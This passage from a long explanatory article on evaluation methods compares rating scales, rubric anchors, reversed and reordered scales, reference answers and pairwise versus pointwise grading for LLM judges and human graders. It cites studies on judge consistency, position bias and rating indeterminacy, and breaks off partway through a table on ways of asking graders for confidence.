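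Pass/fail is weakest when an evaluator wants to pick the best of several answers, because many of them tie. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that even five points produce many ties. A Llama 70B judge scored the preferred answer in a pair strictly higher only 50.1% of the time and tied the two in about 42% of pairs. In Gondara and colleagues' experiment, each request had about four candidate answers. Pass/fail left a tie for first place on 77–78% of requests, compared with 60–66% for 1–5 and 40–47% for 0–100. With DeepSeek as the judge and ties broken at random, the selected answer was one that GPT-4 had rated highest in 50.5% of cases for pass/fail, 58.2% for 1–5 and 60.7% for 0–100. GPT-4's scores were the only reference, so these percentages measure agreement between models, not agreement with people.

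Kendall's tau-b, a common measure of ranking agreement, hides the problem. Suppose the true order of three answers is A, B, C, and a judge passes A and B and fails C. The judge puts two of the three pairs in the right order and ties the third. The simpler tau-a counts the tie as no agreement and gives 2/3. Tau-b adjusts for ties and gives 0.82, although an evaluator who used this judge to find the best answer would have to choose between A and B at random, and would pick A only half the time. Pass/fail was the best format for two of the three judges by tau-b, but the worst pointwise format for all three by tau-a.

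How much this matters depends on how the selected answers are used. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 small models, and those trained on selected answers generally beat those trained on randomly chosen ones. Models trained on answers selected with a pass/fail scale did worse than those trained on answers selected with a 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, but most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

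## Do labels, rubrics and examples change the grade?

The number of points on a scale limits how finely a grader can separate answers, while anchors, the descriptions attached to points, define what a score such as 3 means. Suppose two people grade the reply about the Moon on a form that labels only 1 as "very poor" and 5 as "excellent". One gives it a 2 because the cause is wrong, and the other gives it a 4 because the description of the motion is right. If the form adds "3 = describes the motion correctly but gives a wrong cause", both have a reason to choose 3. Anchors can bring grades closer together even when graders already rank the answers in the same order, if the graders use them.

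### Labels on every point or only at the ends

Survey researchers have mostly found that people answer more consistently when every point has a label. Alwin (2007) compared seven-point questions from the National Election Studies and found that reliability over time was 0.72 for the 11 with a label on every point and 0.51 for the 26 with labels only at the ends. The two groups contained different questions, so their topics may explain part of the gap. But Saris and Gallhofer (2007) also found a benefit from full labelling in a meta-analysis of 1,023 survey questions.

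Not every study found that labels help. MeasuringU cites Finn (1972), who found no significant difference in reliability between job ratings made with and without labels, and Andrews (1984), who expected full labelling to help but found that it was associated with lower data quality. *Rating-Scale Labeling in Online Surveys* (Menold, 2020) reports that researchers have seldom tested labels online, although online surveys are closer to how most graders work. Like the surveys on scale length, most of this research concerns people's own opinions rather than agreement between graders, where a shared description should help most.

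The closest equivalent for LLM judges is *Evaluating the Evaluator*, by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024). They gave models of that time three prompts of increasing detail and correlated the grades with human ratings on eight datasets. The shortest prompt asked for a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The next named the criterion, such as "logicality", and the longest also defined the criterion and described each point on the scale.

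| Judge | Ends labelled | Criterion named | Every point described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion brought nearly all of the improvement for the GPT models. The two smallest models gained more from the full descriptions, and Phi-3 did worse with them. The descriptions helped most on stories and step-by-step reasoning, and hardly at all on news summaries, perhaps because a model can already judge a summary's fluency adequately without them.

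These figures probably understate what anchors can do, because correlation doesn't measure whether grades are too high or too low overall, which is the main thing an anchor should fix. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured the error directly and found that their most detailed prompts reduced it, although those prompts added more than descriptions of the scale points.

### Reversing the scale

A judge could also ignore the anchors and give high numbers to answers it favours. On an ordinary scale nobody would notice, because high numbers mean good answers anyway. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, separated the two by turning the scale round:

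1. The judge grades every answer on an ordinary scale, where 5 means excellent.
2. It grades the same answers on a reversed scale, where 1 means excellent. The rest of the prompt stays the same.
3. The researchers convert each reversed grade back by subtracting it from the sum of the lowest and highest grades. On a scale from 1 to 5, the converted grade is 6 minus the reversed grade.
4. The judge repeats the first step with an identical prompt, which reveals how often its grades change when nothing else does.

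A judge that gives the reply about the Moon a 2 on the ordinary scale should give it a 4 on the reversed one, which converts back to 2. If it gives a 2 both times, the second grade converts to 4, and a poor reply has become a good one. The excess disagreement is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of answers that get the same grade on both ordinary runs, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that get the same grade on the first ordinary run and, after conversion, on the reversed run. Kim and colleagues treat a value above 0.02 as a violation.

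They tested seven judges, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. The excess was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and zero in the other. It exceeded the threshold in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero. The judges' grades therefore depended partly on the numbers themselves, as they did when judges inflated toxicity ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

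Subtracting the ordinary inconsistency changes the picture of individual judges. These are four of the results on SummEval, a set of news summaries:

| Judge | Same grade on a repeat | Same grade after reversal | Excess disagreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |

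Reversing the scale changed 18.1% of GPT-5.4's grades and 19.2% of Gemma-4-31B's, but an identical repeat also changed 13.8% of GPT-5.4's grades and only 2.3% of Gemma's. An evaluator who ran each judge once would face about the same uncertainty with both. Averaging repeated runs would reduce GPT-5.4's noise but not Gemma's dependence on the direction of the scale, and Gemma's consistency across runs would make its grades look trustworthy despite that dependence.

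A reversed scale is unusual, so some of the excess could come from mistakes in using it. Kim and colleagues tested this by running GPT-4o mini twice in each direction on part of SummEval. The two runs gave the same grade 90.2% of the time on the ordinary scale and 86.6% on the reversed one, but grades matched across the two scales only 65.0% of the time. Mistakes that vary from run to run therefore explain little of the gap, though the model could still have misread the scale's direction in the same way each time. The experiment included no human graders, so it doesn't show whether people would handle a reversed scale better.

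Most judges were steadier on criteria they could check against a source, such as whether a summary is consistent with the article, than on coherence and relevance, which need an overall impression. However, GPT-5.4 was least steady on consistency, and judgements of safety were among the most affected even though their criteria were fairly explicit.

One remedy is to average the ordinary grade with the converted reversed grade. Compared with a single ordinary run, this improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. On the benchmarks that use the judge's scores to pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations. For example, Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 82.8% to 85.9%.

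However, two runs would often beat one even if both used the same scale. Kim and colleagues therefore used four open-weight judges to compare two ordinary runs, two reversed runs, and one of each. The mixed pair was not clearly better than both of the others in any of the 20 combinations. With Gemma on RewardBench, it beat two ordinary runs by 2.8 percentage points but two reversed runs by only 0.2, so the reversed scale may simply have suited that benchmark. Averaging across both directions still keeps the evaluator from relying on one arbitrary direction, which can matter for a ranking. On BiGGen-Bench, which gives each question its own rubric, reversing the scale changed the best-rated system for two of the seven judges.

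### The order and names of the points

Smaller changes to a rubric also affect grades. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) were evaluating a financial assistant when they found that adding one example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of unrelated responses. This led to *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which tested five judges on a five-point rubric. The starting prompt listed the points from 1 to 5, used ordinary numerals and gave no reference answer. The table shows the share of BiGGen-Bench grades that changed after each alteration to this prompt.

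| Judge | Points listed from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters A to E | Roman numerals | Full-mark answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

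These percentages overstate the effect of the alterations because they include grades that would have changed without any alteration. Li, Dou and colleagues set the judges' randomness to zero, but Kim and colleagues did too, and their judges still changed between 2% and 36% of their grades on an identical repeat. Most of the changes were also small. When GPT-4o's grade changed under the descending order, it moved by an average of 1.2 points.

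Changes that alter a judge's grades don't necessarily make them worse. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on BiGGen-Bench was 0.567 with the starting prompt, and between 0.563 and 0.595 after the changes to order and names. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend deliberately unconventional layouts, such as a descending order or letter grades, and advise against random orders. Their results support this only for some judges. Letters improved DeepSeek-V3's rank correlation on all four benchmarks but lowered GPT-4o's on three, and GPT-4o's best result on BiGGen-Bench came from the random order. An evaluator would do better to test a few layouts on the judge they plan to use than to adopt one as a rule.

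Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, suggest that order matters because a judge matching an answer to one of five descriptions is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and models often favour options in certain positions. They gave six open-weight judges each rubric in ten orders, arranged so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge with no preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

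Telling the judges to ignore the order made no difference. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third, more than any other change to the prompt. Averaging over several orders also helped. Using three orders improved correlation with human ratings 70% as much as using ten, whereas repeating one fixed order ten times improved it only 8% as much. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. This is compatible with the warning against random orders, because a single random order can work badly for a particular judge, while averaging over several partly cancels their effects.

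The order can also change which answer wins. When Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same prompt, the fixed order and the average over ten orders gave different top answers on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these differences probably come from ties, which averaging over several orders tends to break.

### One rubric or several smaller judgements

An evaluator can put everything into a single rubric or divide the work. Dev and colleagues compared their simplest design, a single prompt with the whole rubric, with four more elaborate methods:

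- In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric with a persona for the grader, more explicit criteria and examples.
- In the list-of-items method, the judge answers yes or no for each required element in a separate call, and the yeses add up to the score.
- In criteria decomposition, a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and software then finds weights for them.
- In prompt optimisation, a program called DSPy searches for the wording and examples that give the lowest error on artificial test answers.

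All four benchmarks had expert grades. PERSUADE contains school essays, HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, BioTAQ contains open-ended biology questions, and TwistDNA records attempts by AI agents to order DNA. The table gives the normalised error (lower is better) for GPT-4.1.

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
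| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best on three benchmarks and practically tied for best on the fourth. Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimised prompts fitted the artificial answers too closely, and that rewriting a rubric can add noise.

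In the worst cases, the grading seems to have broken down rather than just become noisier. With the rewritten HarmBench rubric, four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437. Their average errors are unlikely to be this similar if the models were really judging the answers, so the rubric probably pushed them all towards the same few grades. Similarly, four models had an error of 0.188 with the optimised prompts for TwistDNA. These results are good evidence that evaluators should check an automatically rewritten rubric before using it, but weaker evidence that detail itself makes grading worse.

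Yes-or-no lists gave mixed results. On BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 required elements, the list cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.175 to 0.148. The errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rose slightly. This may be because larger models can track many requirements at once, while smaller ones do better taking them one at a time. But with only 48 responses, most of these differences could be due to chance. On TwistDNA, all five models did worse with the list.

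Dev and colleagues also report that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. This figure measures the benefit of a better model, not of a particular form of rubric, because the baselines were weaker models (GPT-4.1 nano and an older specialist judge called Prometheus) that also used a single rubric. In the small human pilot, three non-experts per benchmark used the same rubrics as the judge. Their error was 0.159 on PERSUADE and 0.187 on BioTAQ, compared with 0.134 and 0.120 for GPT-4.1, although the BioTAQ gap was not significant after allowing for differences between graders.

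A middle course is to ask for a separate score on each of several criteria in one prompt. This takes fewer calls than scoring each criterion separately, but the order of the criteria affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect of order in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion of summary quality differed by 0.80 points on a five-point scale between the criterion's best and worst positions in the list. Putting each criterion in its own call avoids this problem.

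More detail therefore helps when it covers something the judge would otherwise get wrong, such as an unusual meaning of a criterion or the facts an answer must contain. Detail can also change how strict a judge is. The longest prompts made judges less lenient towards wrong answers to exam questions. Evaluators can look for such weaknesses before they rely on a judge, for example with the *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which generates tests for a particular combination of model and rubric.

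### A correct answer in the prompt

An evaluator can describe a good answer in a rubric and can also show the judge an example. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) asked four small open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to grade answers from three question-answering benchmarks on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers were already known to be right or wrong.

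| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the question and answer | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
| Judge also sees the correct answer | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

With the correct answer in the prompt, the gap more than doubled, and the share of right answers that got a 4 or 5 rose from 73.3% to 97.5%. This test was easy because the right answers being graded were the benchmarks' own, so the judges only had to match them to the reference. A real answer may be correct but worded differently, or partly correct, like the reply about the Moon. A stronger judge would also benefit less from the reference, because it could more often produce the right answer itself.

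Results on ordinary responses also show an improvement, but a smaller one. Li, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a full-mark answer to each question and took the majority grade from three runs. The rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on BiGGen-Bench and from 0.55 to 0.63 on FLASK, another set of human-graded responses, though the extra runs may explain part of the increase. Adding a full-mark answer changed more grades than most alterations to the order or names of the scale points, but it was also among the most useful changes.

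Li, Dou and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write reference answers worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, and put one in the prompt with its score. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models then tended to give the response a score close to the example's. A full-mark answer did not have this effect and gave the best or nearly the best accuracy. To illustrate the lower points as well, an evaluator is probably safer using two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, as Xu and colleagues did, than a single mediocre one.

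Showing judges other people's answers helps them less reliably. Guerra and colleagues had judges grade the same answer with and without the views of six simulated people who had discussed the question. Mistral 7B tended to raise its grades when all six were right and lowered them when all six were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two other judges did the opposite. They may have been comparing the answer with the six views, so that it looked better beside wrong ones and worse beside right ones.

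### An earlier score

Many systems ask a model to revise its work until a judge passes it, and the judge may see the score from the previous round. Tversky and Kahneman showed that an irrelevant number can influence people's estimates. They spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The average estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, a different use of the word from the anchors on a rating scale.

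Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for a similar effect in eight judges. The judges graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt gave no history. In another, it described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark. The score contained no information about the text, so an independent judge should have ignored it.

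| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average score fell for every judge, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero for all but Llama 3.1 8B. Larger or more capable models were not clearly less affected. Scores fell least on code review, by 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 points on summaries, creative writing and factual questions.

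The judges may have reacted to earlier scores differently from how people reacted to the wheel. If a score pulled the new grade towards itself, an earlier 0.5 should lower it more than an earlier 3.5. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at a few combinations of model and task and found that a failing score's exact value made little difference, most clearly with GPT-4.1. The judge may have treated the history as a sign that the text had already failed. That would be a reasonable inference in a real revision loop, where earlier scores carry information, but it means that the new grade is no longer an independent check. Because every earlier score was a failing one, the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise the next grade.

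Earlier verdicts can affect category labels as well as numerical scores. In a test on a company's data with human labels, a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of correct judgements to the wrong label. A warning to disregard the history improved accuracy in that test, but in the scoring experiment neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is the safest way to get an independent grade.

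## Should graders score one answer or compare two?

Pairwise grading needs no numbers, so it avoids most arguments about scales and anchors. Public leaderboards such as Arena rank models from pairwise votes. But unlike a score, a comparison shows only which answer is better, not how good each one is.

### What a win rate leaves out

Suppose system X gets a 3 on all ten questions, and system Y gets a 4 on six of them and a 1 on the other four. If a grader compares their answers and always picks the one with the higher score, Y wins 60% of the comparisons, although its mean score is 2.8 and X's is 3.0. The win rate doesn't reflect that Y wins by one point and loses by two. X's win rate also depends on its opponent. It is 40% against Y, 100% against a system that always gets a 2, and 0% against one that always gets a 4.

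Two bad answers still produce a winner, as when the reply about the Moon beat a worse one.

Comparisons can contradict each other. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models compare answers to the same prompts. In 10.8% of cases for the 8B model and 7.6% for the 70B model, the model preferred A to B and B to C, but did not prefer A to C. This cannot happen when each answer has a single score. When the models ranked three answers at once, replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

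### People choose more consistently than they rate

The best evidence for comparisons comes from human annotators. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked people how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. One method used a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. The other was best-worst scaling, in which an annotator sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. These two picks determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two terms.

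A term's score is the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative. Each term appeared in eight groups of four, and ten people judged each group, giving 80 judgements per term. A term picked as most positive 40 times and most negative 8 times would score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad then split the annotations into random halves and correlated the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale, and best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95. The gap was much wider for positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlations were 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale. When annotators rated 180 terms a second time, they changed 37% of their ratings.

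These results may not carry over fully to AI outputs. An annotator can take in four words at a glance, but reading four long answers takes far more work than reading one. Best-worst scores are also relative. Every group has one best and one worst item, so if all items appear equally often, their average score is always zero, even if every answer in a test is replaced with a better one.

### Ratings and choices often conflict

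Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and comparisons for the same answers. People and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated answers from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better answer in a pair or called the two equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie.

| Result for a pair of answers | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
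|---|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One format gives a winner, the other a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats give opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that scoring answers separately and comparing them directly give different results about 60% of the time. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is less serious than picking opposite winners. But when people's ratings and choices both produced a winner, the winners differed in about a third of cases. Overall, people's ratings and choices agreed on 40.6% of pairs, not far above the 33% expected by chance given the same shares of wins and ties.

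The format may not be the main cause of the disagreement between ratings and choices. Bansal and colleagues found that people's ratings and choices agreed 63.1% of the time, giving half credit when only one of the two was "equal". By the same rule, one person's choices agreed with the majority choice of three others 62.7% of the time, so switching formats produced about as much disagreement as switching people. All the answers came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, and many pairs were probably close in quality.

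The conflict still affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on ratings and another on choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. When people compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the system trained on choices won 45.1% of the time and the one trained on ratings won 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the system trained on ratings was ahead by 0.7 points. That lead is too small to mean much, but an evaluator who used only ratings would have seen no advantage for the system trained on choices.

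### Confident wording sways comparisons

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features affect LLM judges more when they compare two answers or when they score each one separately. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred. They then had o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, with instructions not to change the facts, and asked the judge again. The judges were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, and the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5. On average, 35% of preferences flipped when the judges compared answers, and 9% flipped when they scored each answer from 1 to 7.

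Part of this difference arises because scores are coarse. A judge that gives both answers a 6 may keep doing so after a small change, whether or not the change matters. In one test, the original and restyled answers followed their formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called them a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Identical scores were correct in this test, but they would hide a real difference in quality, and earlier tests found that LLM judges often give the same score to answers of unequal quality.

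Another experiment suggests that coarseness is not the whole explanation. One answer followed all three formatting instructions, and the other broke at least one. Judges usually identified the better answer, whether they scored each answer separately or compared the two. After Tripathi and colleagues made the worse answer more assertive, the two larger judges chose correctly much less often in direct comparisons, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions. Their scores remained about as accurate as before.

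*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, but it measures how consistently LLM judges rank whole systems. When judges give scores, they disagree about particular systems in ways that adding test questions doesn't average out. This put a ceiling of 0.600 to 0.798 on the reliability of the rankings, where 1 is perfect. When judges compared answers instead, even the lower bounds on the ceiling were 0.824 and 0.934.

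Both findings can be true, because if every judge favours assertive answers, their comparisons will agree closely and produce the same wrong ranking. Comparisons are therefore most useful when the answers differ in substance but are similar in style. Tripathi and colleagues tested judges from 2024, and confident wording may affect newer models less.

### The order of the two answers

Another weakness of comparisons is that a judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

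In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict 42.1% of the time for a Qwen model and 78.8% for a Gemma model, with other judges in between. Gemma's rate is above the 50% expected from random choice because it picked whichever answer came first about 88% of the time. Other judges favour the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

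Some tests of recent models are more encouraging. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.5 preferred an answer with citations about equally often in either order, with a difference of only 2.7 percentage points. Order affected some other judges more, including DeepSeek and Claude models, but they still declared a tie every time the two answers were identical plain text. In *AgentLens* (2026), which compared Claude Opus and Claude Haiku as coding agents, swapping the order did not change the direction of the difference on any of the five measures. That check used totals, however, so it could miss individual reversals that cancelled each other out.

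The usual precaution is to run every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of runs but shows which verdicts to distrust. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with reference verdicts. The judges' first verdicts matched the reference 60% to 69% of the time when swapping the order didn't change the verdict, but only 47% to 51% of the time, about as often as guessing, when it did. The researchers could also predict reversals from a model's internal activity during the first run, so evaluators with access to that activity might be able to skip some second runs.

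Evaluators who skip the second run should at least give each system the first position equally often. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the first position gave an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, more than the typical difference between the systems being compared. Balancing the order removes this advantage from the total, but the total still includes verdicts that depend only on position, which make real preferences look smaller. In *Who Judges Matters*, the judges' measured preference for models from their own family was about three times as large among pairs where the order made no difference.

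Scoring one answer at a time removes this problem, but Xu and colleagues found that the order of the points in a rubric can still affect the score.

### Ties and "cannot tell"

A tie option lets a grader avoid picking a winner when two answers seem equally good, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It names the same winner both times in 50 pairs, says "equal" both times in 20, says "equal" in only one order in 20, and names different winners in 10. Under the definitions in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, the strict reversal rate is 10%, but the order changed the verdict in 30% of pairs. An evaluator who reported only strict reversals could make a judge look more consistent by adding a tie option.

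The win rate also depends on how the evaluator counts ties. A system with 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties has a win rate of 40% if ties count as zero wins, 55% if each counts as half a win, and 57% if they are excluded from the total. Evaluators can avoid choosing between these methods by reporting the number of wins, losses and ties.

"Equal" and "cannot tell" should be separate options. A grader that says "equal" has judged the two answers to be about equally good, which a grader that doesn't know enough about dietetics to compare two diet plans has not done. Many evaluators merge the two by counting every reversal as a tie, as Bansal and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is a sensible way to treat unreliable verdicts, but the resulting ties are weak evidence that the answers are equally good.

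Forced choices also make disagreement between graders hard to interpret. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared LLM judges with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. When the judges had to pick one of two answers, they agreed with the experts on 68% of choices in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where guessing would give about 50%. The verdicts alone don't show whether the judges missed things that the experts noticed or many pairs were too close to call.

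A single verdict also hides how divided people are, since an 80–20 split and a 51–49 split give the same verdict. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained small LLM judges to predict the share of graders who would prefer each answer. This reduced the average squared error of Gemma-2-9B's predictions from 0.126 to 0.076. However, the preferences came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judges would predict a split among people.

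### When more than one grade is defensible

A forced choice can also hide agreement. Suppose ten people decide whether a comment is toxic, and an LLM judge answers the same question ten times. Three people consider only "toxic" reasonable, three consider only "not toxic" reasonable, and four consider either reasonable. The judge's ten answers split the same way. If each must choose one label, the four people who accept either answer "not toxic", while the judge answers "toxic" in its four such runs. The comment is then labelled "toxic" by three of the ten people but in seven of the judge's ten runs.

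| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Say "toxic" when forced to choose | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Find "toxic" reasonable | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Find "not toxic" reasonable | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The people and the judge read the comment identically, but their majority verdicts are opposite. Very different readings can also produce the same forced choices. If seven people had found only "not toxic" reasonable, the forced choices would still have been three to seven. A website that removes comments when at least half of raters could reasonably call them toxic should remove the comment in the first case and keep it in the second, but it can't distinguish the two cases from forced choices alone.

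Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extended their earlier work on toxic comments to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Each rater marks every option they consider reasonable, which the researchers call a response set. A rater might mark both 2 and 3 for the reply about the Moon.
2. For each answer, the evaluator calculates the share of raters who marked each option. These shares can add up to more than 100%.
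3. The evaluator compares the people's shares with the judge's and averages the squared differences. In the toxicity example the difference is zero.

The judges varied widely in how they settled doubtful cases. Guerdan and colleagues measured how often a judge that chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this rate ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

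This variation changed which judge looked best. On fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one standard measure of agreement with people's forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Across the tasks in the final study, judges chosen with the usual validation methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

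The main weakness of this evidence is that the human data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the response sets that people might have given, using a range of assumptions based on the judges' behaviour. The harm from forcing a choice depends on how often people find several options reasonable. When that was uncommon, the better forced-choice measures did almost as well.

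Response sets also take raters more effort, but evaluators may not need many. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating on 100 items was enough to correct the rest almost as well as full response sets. The "maybe" option from their earlier work is simpler still, and a clearly defined "tie" serves the same purpose in comparisons. Guerdan and colleagues' method covers only scales with separate options, so it doesn't apply directly to continuous scores.

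### Matching the format to the claim

An evaluator who wants to claim that 90% of a system's answers are acceptable needs pointwise grades and a clear definition of "acceptable". A win rate cannot establish this, because a system can beat a terrible opponent with answers that are themselves unacceptable. Pointwise grades are also the natural choice for tracking a system over several years, provided that the judge and rubric stay the same. A win rate can track progress only if the opponent stays fixed, and it stops being informative once the system wins nearly every time.

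Comparisons are better than scores for showing that one system beats another on a particular set of questions, especially when most answers would get the same score. The evaluator should present each pair of answers in both orders, report ties, and check whether the winner merely sounds more confident. The evaluator also needs scores to claim that the winner is *much* better, because a system can win every comparison by a tiny margin.

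Neither format reliably supports fine distinctions near the top of a ranking. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), with GPT-5.1 as the main judge, the exact ranking of system configurations depended on the grading method, but the differences between broad tiers remained. Collecting many votes doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that when researchers at MIT and IBM Research analysed Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first.

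## Can human graders say how sure they are?

A pass counts the same whether the grader was certain or nearly chose to fail the answer. If graders also state their confidence, an evaluator can send uncertain verdicts to a second grader or give confident ones more weight. Both uses work only if confident verdicts are more often correct, and whether anyone can check that depends on how the evaluator asks graders for their confidence.

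### Four ways to ask

Suppose a grader thinks the reply about the Moon should fail, or deserves about a 3 out of 5. An evaluator could ask the grader to express their confidence in one of four formats.

| Format | Possible reply | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| A word | "Fairly sure" it should fail | Whether "fairly sure" verdicts are right more often than "unsure" ones |
| A confidence rating from 1 to 5 | 4 | Whether verdicts rated 4 are right more often than those rated 3 |
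| A probability | 70% that it should fail | Whether about 70% of such verdicts are right |
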